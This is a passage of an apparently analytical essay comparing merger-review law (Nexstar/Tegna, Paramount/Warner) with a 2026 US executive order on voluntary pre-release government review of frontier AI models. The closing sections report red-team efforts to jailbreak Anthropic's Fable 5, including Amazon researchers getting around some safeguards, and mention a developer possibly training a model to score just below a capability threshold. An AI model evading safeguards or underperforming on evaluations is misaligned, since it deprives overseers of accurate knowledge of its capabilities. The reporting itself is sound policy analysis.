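Companies argue that a buyer needs to know at some point that it can keep what it bought. Facebook has been adding features to Instagram since 2012 and has linked the two services' accounts. If a court ordered a sale, Meta would lose that work as well as the app it bought. White & Case also asks whether it is fair to penalize merging companies for market changes nobody expected. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Meta in the appeal, accuses the FTC of "regulator's remorse" in *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026). Although Meta won at trial, it has spent nearly six years in court over deals the agency had let pass.

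On the other hand, a review before a merger closes may come too early to detect the harm. In 2012, Instagram was small and about two years old, and the FTC had to guess what it might become. If that guess were final, it would most benefit companies that buy young rivals before anyone can show that those rivals are a threat. Customers may also notice a problem only after the review, as they seem to have done with Clarcor.

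This argument is weaker for young companies. Regulators who wait can check whether prices rose after a merger, as they could with the hospitals near Chicago. But although the FTC knew far more about social media in 2020 than in 2012, it still had to speculate about what Instagram would have become as an independent company.

A company's claim to finality also depends on why the agency later challenged the deal. DOJ acted against Parker-Hannifin after learning about an overlap it had missed, and a company has little right to benefit from that kind of mistake. Facebook has a better complaint, because the FTC had investigated and then, as Boasberg put it, "changed its mind". The HSR Act's saving clause preserves the government's right to sue later in both situations. Congress could make the end of an investigation binding, but the agencies would then probably be slower to close investigations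 and quicker to issue second requests.

A fixed deadline for suits over notified deals would be a compromise. Under a four-year deadline, DOJ could still have sued Parker-Hannifin, and the FTC would have had to decide about Instagram by 2016, before it had to account for competition from TikTok. But a deadline would also protect mergers whose effects take longer to appear, including the one in *du Pont*. A deadline seems easier to justify for deals that an agency has investigated than for those it never examined.

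Some members of Congress would rather stop more of these purchases at the outset. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 Senate bill, S. 130, that would bar a company with more than half of a market from buying one that has a reasonable probability of competing with it there. An earlier House bill would have required large online platforms to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that a company they wanted to buy was not a nascent or potential competitor. Either rule would reduce the need for late lawsuits but would also block some harmless purchases.

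## Nexstar and Paramount in 2026: one company closed at once, the other agreed to wait

The states that sued Facebook over Instagram and WhatsApp lost their merger claims because they had waited six to eight years. In 2026, state attorneys general sued over two large media mergers before either had closed. Nexstar Media Group, which owns local television stations, bought its rival Tegna the day after the states sued, and a federal judge has kept the two businesses separate since. Paramount Skydance waited to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, settled with the states in September and closed in October. The federal government did not challenge either deal.

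### One day between the lawsuit and the closing

A group of states and DirecTV, a distributor of television channels, sued Nexstar and Tegna on March 18, 2026, arguing that their $6.2 billion deal violated Section 7 of the Clayton Act. The next day, the Media Bureau of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, approved the transfer of Tegna's licenses. According to Axios' *Judge orders Nexstar-Tegna to pause merger* (2026), the full commission did not hold a public vote. Nexstar announced within hours of the approval that it had closed the deal.

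DOJ had let the deal go ahead, and no court order blocked it. The plaintiffs asked Judge Troy Nunley, of the federal district court in Sacramento, for a temporary restraining order, which briefly keeps things as they are until the judge can consider a longer ban. He granted it on March 27, eight days after the closing.

Nexstar already owned Tegna by then, so banning all dealings between them would also have caused problems. In April, The Desk (2026) reported that Nunley had extended the order by a week and changed it to let Nexstar make ordinary debt payments and help cover Tegna's salaries. On April 17, he issued a preliminary injunction, which took effect four days later and lasts until final judgment.

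### Why the judge acted after the closing

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff generally has to show that it is likely to win and that without one it would suffer harm a later judgment could not repair. The judge also considers the public interest. Nunley found for the plaintiffs on all three points, according to The Colorado Sun, and concluded that the public interest favored what he called a "hold-separate order".

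Awful Announcing reported that part of his concern was the threat of blackouts. DirecTV and other distributors pay station owners to carry their stations. If the two sides can't agree on a price, the owner can withdraw its stations, and subscribers lose them until the dispute ends. An owner with two of the main stations in a city can threaten to withdraw both at once, which makes it easier to demand a higher price.

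Nunley also found that economies of scale lead owners to consolidate newsrooms, which lowers the quality of local journalism, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of the decision. Nexstar had made commitments to the FCC, but he held that they had no bearing on whether the merger broke antitrust law. The companies also failed to explain adequately why an injunction would keep them from investing more in local news.

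The closing had changed Tegna's owner but probably not much about how its stations operated. The Colorado Sun reported that the merger plans included potential layoffs and station consolidations. A court would have struggled to reverse those later. An order eight days after the closing could still prevent most of them, while the FTC's interim order against CB&I had come too late to do the same.

The plaintiffs had to put up a total of only $10,000 for the injunction, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Preliminary Injunction Ices Nexstar, Which Will Appeal Ruling*. Federal courts usually require this money in case the injunction turns out to be wrong, and the sum normally limits what a defendant can recover. Nexstar would therefore get almost nothing for the lost time even if it won the case.

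### What the hold-separate order requires

The main terms appear in a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order* (2026), and in Awful Announcing's report:

- Nexstar and Tegna may not take any step to integrate or consolidate until final judgment.
- Nexstar must let Tegna operate as a separate, independently managed business. Tegna must have its own management, which must follow the practices from before the closing.
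- Nexstar must keep Tegna economically viable and an active competitor.
- Nexstar must have controls that prevent the sharing of competitively sensitive information.
- Nexstar may not influence Tegna's management.
- Nexstar may appoint Tegna's officers only where Tegna needs them to comply with the order. It may not choose its own employees or anyone who worked for it in the previous six months, and no Tegna officer may also be an officer of Nexstar.

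The order still lets Nexstar take steps to meet its obligations under securities law and its debt agreements. Nexstar can also hold Tegna to the merger agreement's interim covenants, which restrict large transactions, among other things.

Nexstar therefore owns Tegna but has to help it compete against Nexstar's own stations. Illumina faced the same difficulty when it ran Grail separately. An order can forbid Nexstar to give Tegna's managers instructions, but they know Nexstar may be their boss after the trial.

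### The dispute over Tegna's board

Nunley's order kept Nexstar's people out of Tegna's executive offices but did not mention Tegna's board. On May 7, Nexstar's chief executive, Perry Sook, told investors that large Tegna transactions needed the approval of Tegna's board, "which is comprised of Nexstar executives". He said the courts had approved the arrangement. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the remaining Tegna managers had only limited roles and that Nexstar had to make the decisions for Tegna's stations.

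The plaintiffs asked Nexstar for an explanation on May 22. Three weeks later, Nexstar disclosed that Tegna's five directors were four of Nexstar's most senior executives and a former president of its broadcasting business, now a Nexstar consultant. The board had approved a change to Tegna's budget based on a forecast from Tegna's finance staff. According to Plaintiff States and DIRECTV's *Plaintiffs' Notice and Motion for Clarification of Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), Nexstar would not say what information the directors had seen before approving the change. It also refused to answer more questions outside formal discovery, where it would have 30 days to answer each request.

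On July 22, the plaintiffs asked Nunley to bar Nexstar's people from the board, require regular compliance reports and make Nexstar answer compliance questions within seven days.

Nexstar replied that other parts of the order listed directors and officers separately, so a ban on officers did not cover directors. It also relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports. Nexstar's accounts now include Tegna's, and Nexstar argued that the two executives could not vouch for those accounts without seats on Tegna's board. It had offered to have its executives step aside from any matter the injunction barred them from handling, leaving the consultant to decide.

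Nunley granted the plaintiffs' motion on August 6, four weeks before the scheduled hearing. He wrote that the order referred to officers because Nexstar had used that word when it asked for permission to appoint them. He found that a board of Nexstar executives would "undoubtedly" influence Tegna's management, and he called Nexstar's reading of the order "entirely disingenuous". Nexstar's main evidence for its accounting argument was declarations from the two executives themselves, and none of the rules it cited required a board seat. The plaintiffs had pointed out that executives can rely on certifications from finance staff.

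Nunley had also just learned that Nexstar had put three of its officials on Tegna's board on the day the plaintiffs asked for the restraining order. Tegna announced this in a securities filing on March 20, but neither company told the court, even in a report on their compliance with the order. Nunley called their conduct "brazen" and formally admonished them for lack of candor.

Nexstar's reading of the order was not absurd, and a court should punish a company only for breaking a clear rule. The plaintiffs asked Nunley to clarify the injunction, not to hold Nexstar in contempt, and his ruling now gives fair warning. Nexstar's silence about directors is harder to defend, because it had asked for permission to appoint officers and could have asked about directors too.

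A ban on closing would have been much simpler to enforce. Because Nexstar already owned Tegna, Nunley had to make rules about its debts, wages, officers and directors within five months. The plaintiffs learned of the problem with the board from an investor call and a news report seven weeks after the closing.

### The appeal and the trial

Nexstar appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction* (Patton, 2026) reported on July 8 that the company wants at least a narrower order. A spokesperson said the lawsuit reflected "an outdated view of the media space" and protected DirecTV, which has private equity owners.

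Nexstar had already asked Nunley to limit any injunction to particular market areas. This is probably its best argument, because stations compete directly when they are in the same city, and the order also freezes stations in places where the companies do not overlap. But distributors often negotiate for all of an owner's stations at once, and half of Tegna might not be a viable competitor on its own.

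On July 9, the D.C. Circuit granted the FCC's request to dismiss appeals against the agency's approval of the deal (Jacobson, 2026, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*). Opponents had argued that the FCC could not waive the federal cap on how much of the national audience one owner may reach, and that its Media Bureau could not approve the transfer on its own. The FCC's approval stands, but it does not release Nexstar from the antitrust injunction.

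Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on November 17, as Jacobson (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*. No decision had been reported by early December. Nunley has set the trial for July 6, 2027, more than fifteen months after the closing. The thirteen states now suing include Indiana, Kansas and Pennsylvania, which have Republican attorneys general, so the challenge to the Republican administration's decision is bipartisan.

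### Why federal approval did not protect Nexstar

The states and DirecTV did not need the federal government's agreement to sue. Section 16 of the Clayton Act, which the states had used against Facebook, lets any person threatened with loss from an antitrust violation ask a federal court for an injunction. When DOJ closes an investigation, it decides only that it will not sue. No court has ruled on the merger, so there is no judgment to bind anyone else.

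In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court showed how far Section 16 reaches. American Stores, a supermarket company, had bought Lucky Stores, a competitor in California. The FTC reviewed the deal and settled with American Stores, which agreed to sell some supermarkets. California sued the day after the FTC gave its final approval. A district judge ordered American Stores to keep the Lucky stores separate, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. It thought that Section 16 did not allow a divestiture and that the hold-separate order was much the same thing.

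The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a court may order a divestiture in a suit by a state or a private party, even after a merger has closed. A state can therefore try to break up a merger that a federal agency has examined and approved on conditions. The plaintiff must still show a threat to its own interests, and can lose under the doctrine of laches if it waited too long to sue. That defense is very unlikely to work against the plaintiffs who sued Nexstar, because they filed a day before the closing.

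A private company used the same power in *Steves and Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021). Steves makes interior doors and bought the molded panels for them from JELD-WEN. In 2012, JELD-WEN merged with one of the other two American suppliers. DOJ investigated at the time and took no action. After Steves complained, DOJ closed a second investigation in 2016. Steves then sued, and a jury found the merger unlawful. The judge ordered JELD-WEN to sell a factory in Towanda, Pennsylvania, and the federal appeals court in Richmond upheld that order in 2021. JELD-WEN sold the factory in January 2025, more than twelve years after the merger.

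Cases like Steves's remain rare because they are expensive and a customer that sues its supplier may still depend on that supplier during the trial. States have more money and less to fear, and DirecTV and the states could share the work against Nexstar. But neither a state nor a customer gets an automatic delay like the HSR waiting period. If the companies are ready to close, the plaintiffs must get a judge to act within days.

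### Paramount's eight months between expiry and closing

Paramount's waiting period ended before it had a deal with Warner. In December 2025, Warner agreed to sell its studio and streaming businesses to Netflix, and Paramount responded with a hostile bid for the whole company. In a tender offer, the bidder's own filing starts the waiting period, so Paramount did not need Warner's cooperation to start it. The period expired on February 19, 2026, and Paramount announced that there was "no statutory impediment" to closing in the United States.

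The statement accurately described the waiting period's expiry, which is not clearance, but Paramount had no deal to close yet. It announced an agreement with Warner on February 27, and Warner's shareholders approved the sale in April. DOJ kept investigating for almost four months after the waiting period ended.

DOJ closed its review of the Paramount deal on June 12 without imposing conditions and announced the decision publicly. Bloomberg Government's *Bonta Calls DOJ's Statement on Paramount Deal 'Shameless'* reports that DOJ had issued only one other closing statement since President Trump returned to office. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the states' trust in DOJ's antitrust enforcement "has been destroyed".

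Twelve states sued on July 13 to block the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. In *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office says the deal would combine two of the five major film distributors and two of the five major owners of basic cable channels, at the expense of movie theaters, cable distributors and audiences. On July 20, the office announced in *Quiet on the Set! Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical, Early Win* (2026) that a federal court had granted a temporary restraining order.

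Paramount's decision to wait was therefore only partly voluntary. On July 24, four days after that announcement, the companies agreed not to close until June 1, 2027, or a court decision on the states' claims, whichever came first. If the states won, the merger would stay blocked during an appeal, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

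In return, Paramount avoided a fight over a preliminary injunction that it might have lost. Cheng and Manfredi (2026), in *Did Paramount Really Delay Its Warner Bros. Takeover?*, describe the move as staking the deal on a single trial. The court set that trial for March 2, 2027, as Wulfsohn (2026) reported in *Paramount-Warner Bros Discovery antitrust trial date set*. The date might have caused another problem, because an HSR notification lapses one year after the waiting period ends. Unless Paramount had already filed again, it would have needed a new filing and a new waiting period to close after February 19, 2027.

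### The settlement

By August, Paramount wanted to negotiate. The Washington Examiner's *Rob Bonta calls Paramount's threat to ditch California 'blackmail'* (2026) says Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, reportedly planned to move the business out of California as soon as October 1 if Bonta refused settlement talks. The two sides filed a settlement on September 21. A judge approved it on September 30, finding that it reflected a "good faith approach" to the competition concerns, according to Law360's *Paramount Gets OK On Deal With State AGs Over Merger*. Paramount closed the purchase on October 6 and renamed the combined company Skydance.

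The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Consent Decree* (2026) requires Skydance to sell BET and its sister channels, VH1, Comedy Central, Smithsonian, Destination America and Science. Skydance must also release at least 30 films a year in American theaters in 2027 and 2028, and at least 32 a year from 2029 to 2031, a total of at least 156. A compliance monitor and a trustee will oversee the commitments. The companies did not admit breaking any law.

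The states got promises that DOJ had not asked for, but the merger went ahead largely intact. Skydance kept both film studios, HBO, CNN and most of the cable networks. The minimum number of films directly addresses the worry that a merged studio would make fewer, although theaters also care whether audiences want to see them. Skydance also agreed to set up a board to protect the independence of its news operations (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*). Critics doubt that the board will matter much, because Ellison will have a lot of say over who sits on it.

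### What the delay fee cost

Paramount had promised Warner's shareholders about $650 million for each quarter that the deal was late, compensation for waiting that is often called a ticking fee. The day after the states sued, Cheng (2026) warned in *Paramount-Warner Bros. May Face Devastating Delay With State Antitrust Suit* that a delay could be devastating.

The final payment shows how little of the fee Paramount ended up owing. It paid $81 billion for Warner's shares at a price of $31 each, so there were about 2.6 billion shares, and $650 million a quarter comes to 25 cents a share. Parlevliet (2026), in *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery Merger Closes*, gives the amount shareholders received as $31.01666668, or about 1.67 cents above the price. If the fee built up daily over a 90-day quarter, six days of it would be

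6 × $0.25 ÷ 90 ≈ $0.0167

The match is almost exact, so the fee very probably began on October 1, and Paramount paid it for the six days through October 6. At about $7.2 million a day, that came to around $43 million. The same daily rate gives the cost of later closings.

| Closing date | Days of fee | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 6, 2026 (actual) | 6 | $43 million |
| March 2, 2027 (start of the trial) | 153 | $1.1 billion |
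| June 1, 2027 (end of the agreed wait) | 244 | $1.8 billion |

These dates may explain the hurry in September. Paramount settled nine days before the end of the month, and the judge approved the deal on the last day before the fee began. The states could probably work out the date too, which would have helped them negotiate.

Still, the fee was not a strong reason to close early. Over a full year it would have come to $1 on a $31 share, or 3.2 percent, which is probably less than the interest on the money Paramount had to borrow for the purchase. It didn't have to borrow that money while it waited.

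### What each company gained and paid

| | Nexstar and Tegna | Paramount and Warner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size, with debt | $6.2 billion | nearly $111 billion |
| States sued | March 18, 2026 | July 13, 2026 |
| First court order | March 27, after closing | by July 20, before closing |
| Closing | March 19, 2026 | October 6, 2026 |
| Trial | July 6, 2027 | none, because of the settlement |
| Free to combine by early December 2026 | no | yes, apart from the channels to be sold |

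Paramount closed 85 days after the states sued. It paid about $43 million in delay fees, gave up some cable channels and accepted five years of commitments. In return, the states' lawsuit ended and Paramount could begin combining the companies at once. Even without the agreement to wait, it might not have been able to close much earlier with the same financing, because the FCC did not approve the large stakes of its investors from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates until September.

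Nexstar has owned Tegna for more than eight months and still cannot combine the two companies. It paid the full price up front and gets Tegna's profits, but not the savings that were a main reason for the purchase. If Nexstar had borrowed all $6.2 billion at 7 percent, a rate assumed for illustration, the interest up to the trial date would be about $560 million. Tegna's profits offset some or all of that. The larger risk is that Nexstar loses the case in 2027 and has to sell stations, perhaps at a poor price, after their best managers have worked for more than a year without knowing who would own the stations.

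Because Nexstar closed, its merger agreement can no longer expire, and Tegna's former shareholders cannot walk away or ask for more money. Paramount lacked that security while it waited. Nexstar has also conceded nothing to the states so far. If the Ninth Circuit narrows the injunction, Nexstar could combine many of the stations before the trial, and if it wins the case, it will keep everything without selling a channel or accepting a monitor. Paramount's better result so far depends partly on the states' willingness to settle, and two cases are too few to show that waiting is generally wiser.

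The timing of the court orders may also have mattered more than the companies' own inclinations. The states sued Nexstar one day before it closed and got a restraining order eight days after. They sued Paramount while it was still unable or unwilling to close, and got an order within about a week. If a judge had blocked the closing on March 18, Nexstar would have faced much the same choice as Paramount, between a long wait for trial and a settlement.

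## The US executive order of June 2026: a 30-day AI review with no duty to wait

The HSR Act makes companies wait before they close a merger. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that provides for a 30-day government review of some new AI models but does not require developers to wait for the review before releasing them. Most of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defense of computer networks. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine frontier models before release. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

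The government already had this kind of pre-release access on a smaller scale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI to see their major new models before and after release. The order added a time limit and gave an intelligence agency the leading role in choosing models.

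### Who decides that a model is covered

The review applies to "covered frontier models", which the order does not define. Instead, the order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser.

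A company planning a merger can look up the HSR threshold, but an AI developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which has public criteria for classifying models by risk.

The tests in the order measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify.

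The order also provides no test for the review. Merger investigators have the Clayton Act's test, but Section 3 specifies no finding that would count against releasing a model, so it is hard to say what a completed review would have settled.

### Thirty days, counted backward

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early and might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release can come later, on a date the order doesn't regulate. Some accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), count the 30 days back from the public release, but the text ties them to the planned partner release.

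Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to a group of banks and hospitals on October 5, 2026. It could give the government access on September 5, the earliest date the order envisages, or wait until September 28 and leave reviewers a week, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum and no minimum. An HSR waiting period runs forward from the filing date, and companies can't shorten it on their own. Under the order, the developer picks the release date, and the review has to fit in before it.

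In this example, October 5 is day 31, and the order requires nothing of anyone that day. Officials don't have to report a result, and the developer doesn't have to ask whether they have finished. If officials found something alarming on day 29, they could ask the developer to wait, but the order would not stop it from refusing. The last clause of Section 3 bars officials from treating the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for building or releasing a new AI model.

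That disclaimer applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to issue a directive that led Anthropic to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the nonprofit Protect Democracy recounts in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

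An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days for its review. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases. Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him. Like the 30-day review, the 90-day review would have been voluntary, so a developer could have cut it short.

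### The order beside the HSR Act

| | HSR Act | Executive Order 14409 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Deal size and other published tests | Classified threshold, applied by the NSA director |
| Clock | Usually 30 days forward from filing | Up to 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners |
| Power to extend | Second request | None |
| Bar on proceeding | Closing is illegal during the wait | None |
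| Penalty | Up to $53,088 a day | None |
| Confidentiality | Filings are nonpublic by law | "Appropriate" protections, left to the framework |
| What silence means | The companies may close, but have no clearance | Not stated |
| Power to act later | Preserved by the saving clause | Preserved by Section 5 |

The order's most important omission is a bar on releasing a model before the review ends. Without that bar, officials have no violation to penalize, and a power to extend the review would give them more time with the model but would not delay its release. The president could not simply have added a fine for early release, since that would normally take an act of Congress.

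The government's silence therefore has less legal effect than it does in merger review. Closing becomes legal when an HSR waiting period expires, whereas an AI developer was already free to release its model before the 30 days ended. The order also has no equivalent of early termination, by which merging companies learn that both agencies have finished.

The order most resembles the HSR Act in leaving the government free to act after the review. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and heard no objection could not use the order to stop an agency from acting the next day. It would also need a contract or another law to enforce the promised confidentiality.

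It is too early to know whether officials will usually leave AI models alone after a review, as the merger agencies do with deals. The Congressional Research Service suggests that participants may work more closely with security agencies but also face more probing questions about how they built and tested their models. It adds that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers.

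A contract could still create a duty to wait, as timing agreements do for merging companies. AI companies submit their models under agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Those terms could include a promise not to release a model before a certain date, but there is no public evidence that any company has made such a promise.

### What is known of the August framework

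On August 3, the White House said it had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official gave no details of how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters, 2026).

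Staff went over the framework with companies the next day. Forlini lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms among those attending. Axios, citing three people familiar with the discussions, first reported that the White House did not plan to publish the document (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from another report that day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on accounts from several people briefed on the meetings. They describe a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security" could cover more than hacking, but that is hard to tell without the text.

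During the review, the model would be in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Employees' access would be limited. Axios does not specify whose employees, but Protect Democracy takes them to be the developer's. If that is right, the review would burden the developer even without a bar on release, because its engineers would have less access to their own model while preparing to launch it.

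Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testing a near-final version is more informative, since a model can change a good deal during development, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

Several officials from across the administration would take part in the review, and no single office would be in charge, whereas merging companies know which agency to contact.

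The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This claim also comes from Axios, whose sources added that the framework should not be read as restricting open models after their release. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry these models were exempt for now but that they were considering extending the framework to them. The two accounts agree, though both describe the same day's meetings. The exclusion is probably real, but it is not in the executive order, which refers only to "AI models". There is no sign that officials have since extended the framework to open-weight models.

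The exemption makes little difference for Chinese developers, since a voluntary American review would hardly reach them anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The exemption is more serious for American open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

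### Whether a developer can tell that a review is over

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Next Web argued that the classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and 30-day preview together create a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge.

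If a developer must in effect pass the review before releasing a model, it also needs to know when it has passed. It can count 30 days, but officials don't have to announce that they have finished, and a developer that can't see the criteria can't work out whether its model meets them. In its warning letters, the FTC at least told companies, rightly or wrongly, that an investigation was still open. An AI developer may hear nothing and be unable to tell whether the review is finished, abandoned, or about to lead to an export-control order.

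This criticism applies less to the companies at the August meetings, because they have seen the framework and it may require officials to tell them when a review ends. Smaller developers are worse off. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry feared that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics worried Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

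The administration presents the voluntary approach as a way to improve security without slowing the industry. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Officials could also set up a voluntary program in 60 days without waiting for Congress, and developers may show them more if they cooperate willingly than if they are legally required to.

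The NSA has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If it published them, foreign governments could learn what it can measure, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold.

That reasoning doesn't apply to the procedure, because companies could know how to submit a model, which office will answer them and how a review ends without learning anything about the tests. Merger review works this way, with confidential files and public rules. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. When asked, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That explains why the White House is allowed to withhold the framework but gives no reason for doing so.

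The review may also not be entirely voluntary. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Soon after the signing, the law firm Skadden advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer that has seen the government use export controls against a competitor has an obvious reason to leave that time in its schedule.

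The same doubt affects the argument over legal authority. Protect Democracy complains that the government has taken control of AI releases "without any apparent statutory authorization". The government needs little authority to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily, but much more if they can expect to be penalized for refusing. Whether they can expect that depends on how officials treat the first major developer to decline, and none is publicly known to have done so.

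### Still unpublished in December

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, the law Bloomberg had used to get the FTC's warning letters. The government soon released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, was involved in the discussions.

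The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is no sign that it had published the framework by early December.

A report on November 8 raised a different concern, about the independence of the government's AI experts. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If these officials help review new models, the White House could influence the results without issuing a decision that a developer could challenge.

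Congress could replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an option and cites a House bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. To work like the HSR Act, such a law would also have to forbid release until the evaluation was complete or a deadline had passed.

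## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: one AI model withdrawn after release, one held back before it

A week after President Trump signed the June order on AI reviews, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public. Three days later, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent the company a directive under export-control law, and Anthropic shut the model down for every customer until July 1. OpenAI at first released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies because the government had asked for a limited preview, then released it to the public 13 days later. No law required either company to get permission before releasing a model.

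### What officials had seen before June 9

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find software flaws before attackers do. Fable 5 was for everyone, and its safeguards passed risky requests, such as those about hacking, to an older and weaker model. These safeguards mattered a great deal because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

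According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the British institute had made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing.

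Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In the account that officials gave for Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), they asked Anthropic on June 12, three days after the launch, to pause the release. An official told Mitchell that same day that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, which could suggest a request before the launch, but the account in Politico is fuller.

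No formal review of Fable 5 was open when Anthropic released it, because the framework for such reviews did not exist until August. There is also no good evidence that officials objected informally before the release, although some had doubts that they apparently kept from the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch.

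The NSA was worried partly about who had access to the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

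Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, before the new review process was in place. The order did not ask developers to hold back their models until then. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that releasing the model this early probably annoyed the administration anyway, which may be true.

This is closest to Parker-Hannifin's case among the mergers. Officials let the release go ahead, then changed their minds when another company brought them new information, much as customers' complaints had prompted the suit over Parker-Hannifin's purchase of Clarcor.

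### The order and the shutdown

The new information came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on what prompted him. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked the company for feedback, while two sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the matter on a call about something else. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios.

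The timing of the next day's events comes mostly from Anthropic and people close to it:

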